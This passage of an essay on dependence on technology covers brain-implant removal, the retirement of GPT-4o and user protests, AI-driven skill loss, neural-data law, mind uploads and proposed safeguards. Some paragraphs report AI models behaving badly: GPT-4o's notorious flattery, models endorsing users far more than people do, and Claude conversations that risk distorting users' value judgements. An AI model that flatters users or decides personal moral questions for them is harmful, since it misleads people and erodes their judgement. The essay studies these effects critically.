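Patients in such trials usually agree at the start that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this consent may not be enough to justify removing it years later. A patient can't know before the operation what living with the implant will be like, and afterwards it may have become part of how they act and see themselves. The original consent was valid, but Zhao and Lin think researchers should ask again before removing a device someone has come to depend on.

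Asking again seems right, though a device could change people so that they wanted to keep it, as a habit-forming drug does. A simple reason to trust Leggett's later preference is that she had stopped having seizures. The harder problem is practical, because NeuroVista would no longer have been there to help if the battery had run out or the wound had become infected. A right to refuse removal would have been of little use to her without someone to maintain the implant.

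Ethics committees have begun to notice the problem of dependence on implants. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* examines the deliberations of Dutch research ethics committees. One committee wanted researchers to tell patients clearly that they would remove the device when the study ended. It also wanted patients to keep access at no cost if they wished, which is hard to combine with the first request. Patients with deep brain stimulators had less to worry about, because the devices were already standard care and ordinary hospitals would keep supporting them.

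In March 2026 China approved an implant called NEO, which helps paralysed people move their hands. Zhao and Lin describe it as the first invasive brain-computer interface that any country has approved for routine clinical use. As more such products reach ordinary hospitals, patients are less likely to depend on a single research team, but more people could lose an implant if a manufacturer failed.

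### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People who relied on GPT-4o could stop using it without surgery. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, but it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because most people on free accounts couldn't choose it. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1% could easily be several hundred thousand people.

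*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the nine days around the model's first removal. About 13% described relying on the model for work and other tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user wrote that a companion called Rui would not be Rui on another model. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship", a relationship that the user can't take to another company. Users claimed rights in 52% of posts with words such as "forced", and in 15% of posts with weaker or no language about choice. But only 31 posts used such strong words, and the whole sample came from 381 accounts.

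*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, found the same lack of alternatives in 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing could adequately replace it. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about switching to something else. These users averaged almost ten posts each and had chosen to post under a campaign slogan, which anyone who switched happily had no reason to do. Their posts therefore can't show how many ordinary users felt unable to leave.

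Some of them may have been mistaken about what they had lost. They called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and did not find that empathy had changed. Their distress was still real, since people can miss a familiar companion without being able to say what is different.

OpenAI had another reason besides low use to retire GPT-4o. The model was notorious for flattery and produced most of the messages in the Stanford study of delusional conversations. A right to keep any model for ever would have preserved that flattery along with the friendship users valued. The way OpenAI makes changes is easier to criticise. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, even if the user had chosen another. The switch may have been safer, but users who thought they were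 talking to a trusted companion had no say in it.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after its retirement. In October 2026, one supporter asked OpenAI to release the finished model without its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had retired the model as old yet still considered it valuable enough to withhold permanently. Releasing it would end users' dependence on OpenAI, but would also stop the company from correcting or withdrawing the model if it harmed people. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users complained about that model's retirement too in November, so their dissatisfaction evidently doesn't depend on one unusually flattering model.

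### When unaided skill fades

Even a user with many suppliers may be unable to go back to working unaided. Erler and Müller discuss the worry that people who hand their reasoning to an AI adviser will lose the ability through lack of practice. This was mainly an argument when they wrote, but researchers have since tested it.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the drop was due to AI, doctors can lose some of a well-practised skill within months. But the researchers did not assign centres at random to introduce AI, and the doctors' workload or patients may also have changed.

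Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was also not reliably faster at the original task. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach and may have been more curious.

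The design of the tool also matters. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, but when they later worked alone, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and removed most of the later harm.

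Unlike the Polish doctors, who lost a skill they already had, the programmers and students failed to gain one. This may make them more vulnerable to coercive dependence, because someone who has never worked without AI can't go back to doing so if the supplier raises its price.

AI can weaken people's judgement as well as their skills. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. People who become dependent in this way may still feel that they are thinking for themselves.

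Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They reported in January 2026 that about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort a user's value judgements, for example because Claude decided for the user whether a partner had behaved badly. About one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort what the user did. These rates are low, but 10 million conversations would include nearly 4,800 of the first kind. The researchers measured potential and could rarely tell whether harm had followed.

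Erler and Müller do not think people should keep every skill. They imagine Theodore, who wants to save for retirement but does not want to study investing. He can sensibly leave his investments to an adviser and spend the time on something he enjoys. They find this reasoning less convincing for moral decisions, because someone who can only repeat an AI's reasons for a serious choice has failed to develop an important part of themselves. An AI that asked questions, as Socrates did, might instead strengthen a person's moral thinking.

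That distinction seems right for many private choices, but it leaves out people whose job is to check the AI. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas alone is also less able to notice when the software has missed one, so the doctor's dependence puts patients at risk too.

### Who can look inside a brain

Companies that supply brain-reading devices may learn things that users would rather keep private. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, describes in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) how some employers already use headgear with electrical sensors to detect tiredness in miners and drivers. She accepts that this can save lives when the worker drives a heavy lorry. She worries much more about employers who track the attention or mood of office staff, and argues for a right to "cognitive liberty", which would cover mental privacy, freedom of thought and control over one's own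 brain.

Erler and Müller are less sure that monitoring attention violates mental privacy. Teachers already watch for pupils who look distracted, and employers already require staff to attend training. They see better objections in the feeling of constant surveillance and in a possible right to let one's mind wander. They also doubt the technology, because a headset might show that someone is concentrating but not whether it is on a spreadsheet or a phone.

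A bored pupil can look at the board and think about football without the teacher noticing, but an accurate headset would detect it. An inaccurate one might be worse, because an employee who had been concentrating would have to dispute a false reading of their own mind. If the boss requires the headset, an employee who refuses to wear it to protect their privacy has to give up the job.

Implants can pick up more than headsets can. In August 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported that they had decoded inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, from implants in the brains of people with severe paralysis. The software got 74% of words right at best. It could also pick up some words that participants had not meant to express, such as numbers they were counting in their heads. The researchers therefore tried a mental password, an unusual phrase that the user had to think of before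 decoding began. The software recognised it more than 98% of the time. Such a password protects people from accidental disclosure, but it wouldn't help much against a company that controlled the software and wanted to listen.

### Neural-data law

In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, brought the first big test case after buying a headset from the American company Emotiv. With the free licence, he couldn't export his own brain data, although the company kept it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data.

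In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno had already proposed four rights of this kind: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last would protect people from unwanted changes to their sense of who they are, and so might have helped Leggett. Laws since then have dealt mostly with privacy.

In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and other states have followed. California lets people limit how companies use such data. But its definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from other information, so it wouldn't cover an AI's guess about a worker's mood based on typing speed. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety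 reasons and doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so employers could still use headgear to detect drowsy drivers.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, after work by an expert group that Farahany co-chaired. It covers products from design to disposal and recommends that governments protect mental privacy and prevent misuse at work. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, it also includes a warning about products that could influence behaviour or foster dependency. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes.

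The privacy laws would help people like Girardi, who want their data back or destroyed, more than people whose device is about to stop working. Deleting Leggett's data would not have restored her warnings, and it might have made it harder for another company to rebuild the program that had learned to interpret her brain activity.

### Who would own an upload's computer

An uploaded mind would depend on its supplier for everything. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and predicts that technology billionaires would never let ordinary people join them. Torres is too confident about this, since these billionaires made their fortunes by selling products to as many people as possible. But ownership of the computers would matter even if uploading were cheap and open to everyone.

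A company that ran an upload could pause it, slow it down, copy it or change it. It could read every thought, because the thoughts would be data on its own machines. It could also raise its fees, and an upload that couldn't pay would lose the hardware its mind runs on. Even without an explicit threat, an upload that knew the company had these powers would have good reason to avoid annoying it.

Chatbot users could protect themselves by moving their records to a competitor. Moving an upload is more complicated because the new company would start a copy and the old one would delete the original, which would put the upload in Jake Sullivan's position in *Mindscan*. The old company might also keep a copy. An upload could buy its own computer, but it would still need electricity, repairs and people to do physical work, at least until it could control robots.

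Uploads would also face an extreme version of Priya and Tom's race. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson argues that employers could copy the best workers as often as they liked, and that competition would push wages down to little more than the cost of running an upload. Most uploads might then have to keep working to stay switched on. Hanson thinks their lives could still be worth living, but an upload would find it very hard to refuse any enhancement that made its rivals cheaper.

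### Glasses, reading and restored independence

People already depend on many technologies, and few mind. A person who can't see without glasses is helpless if they break. Somebody who can't read is at such a disadvantage that governments force children to learn, which is coercive in Nozick's sense. Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an early complaint about skill loss, that writing would make people forgetful. Writing may have weakened memory, but hardly anyone would give up reading to restore it.

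This is a good reply to anyone who objects to dependence as such. It is less reassuring about AI companies, because people can depend on literacy and glasses without depending on one supplier. No company can withdraw literacy or change what a person's letters mean overnight. Glasses have many makers, and any optician can use the same prescription.

An implant can also make disabled people less dependent on others. Noland Arbaugh used to need someone to set up his mouth stick, and the man with ALS who used a speech implant at home could talk to his family without waiting for someone to interpret him. Leggett's seizures had left her dependent on strangers, but her implant's first warning, which came while she was at the hairdresser's, gave her time to get home and into bed. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* notes that a seizure-predicting device can give patients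 more control by letting them decide what to do next, though it also puts the burden of acting safely on them.

A fair comparison has to include how these people would live without the device. Leggett lost a great deal when surgeons removed the implant, but she had also had three good years. She needed a device that did not depend on the fortunes of one small company. A healthy person who accepts an implant to keep a job has less to gain from it but could face the same risks.

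### Safeguards

Patients would need a right to removal and a separate right to refuse it. Galvin needed someone to take her complaints seriously and remove her implant sooner, while Leggett needed to keep hers. Zhao and Lin would let patients leave a study without automatically agreeing to removal surgery, and would have ethics committees keep reviewing their cases for as long as they had the device. Their proposal is sensible and fairly cheap, but it depends on someone continuing to supply parts and care.

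Guaranteed support would cost more. If an implant needed a hypothetical $5,000 of maintenance a year for 20 years, the maker would have to set aside $100,000 for each patient, ignoring interest. The Argus II sold for about $150,000, so a struggling company might not offer such a guarantee. Regulators could instead require all makers to pay into a shared fund, so that surviving companies would cover the patients of those that failed. That would raise prices and might keep some useful devices off the market.

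Open standards would reduce how much support any one company had to guarantee. If makers published how their implants communicated and deposited the software with a third party, another firm could take over support when a maker failed. Open standards would also make it easier for patients to switch suppliers, which would limit how far a supplier could raise its price. Publishing the details might also help attackers, which is a serious matter for a device that stimulates the brain, so makers would need security that didn't rely on secrecy.

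Chatbot users need less protection than people with implants. Companies could give several months' notice before retiring a model, tell users clearly when they have switched a conversation to a different model, and let users take their records elsewhere. Rui's companion might still say that a chatbot rebuilt from those records wasn't Rui. Employers and schools could protect people's skills by having them regularly work without AI, as airlines have pilots fly by hand.

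None of these measures would stop a race to enhance. In Priya and Tom's contest, enhancing gains each of them 3 whatever the other does, so a rule against it would stop them both if the expected penalty were more than 3. If inspectors caught only half of those who broke the rule, the penalty would have to be more than 6. Sports bodies treat doping in a similar way but make exceptions for medical need, and a rule on implants would need the same exceptions for people like Arbaugh. A law against requiring implants at work would be easier to enforce, and would turn at least the employer's threat back into an offer. But it wouldn't protect a self-employed translator from faster rivals, or a country from another that enhanced its soldiers.
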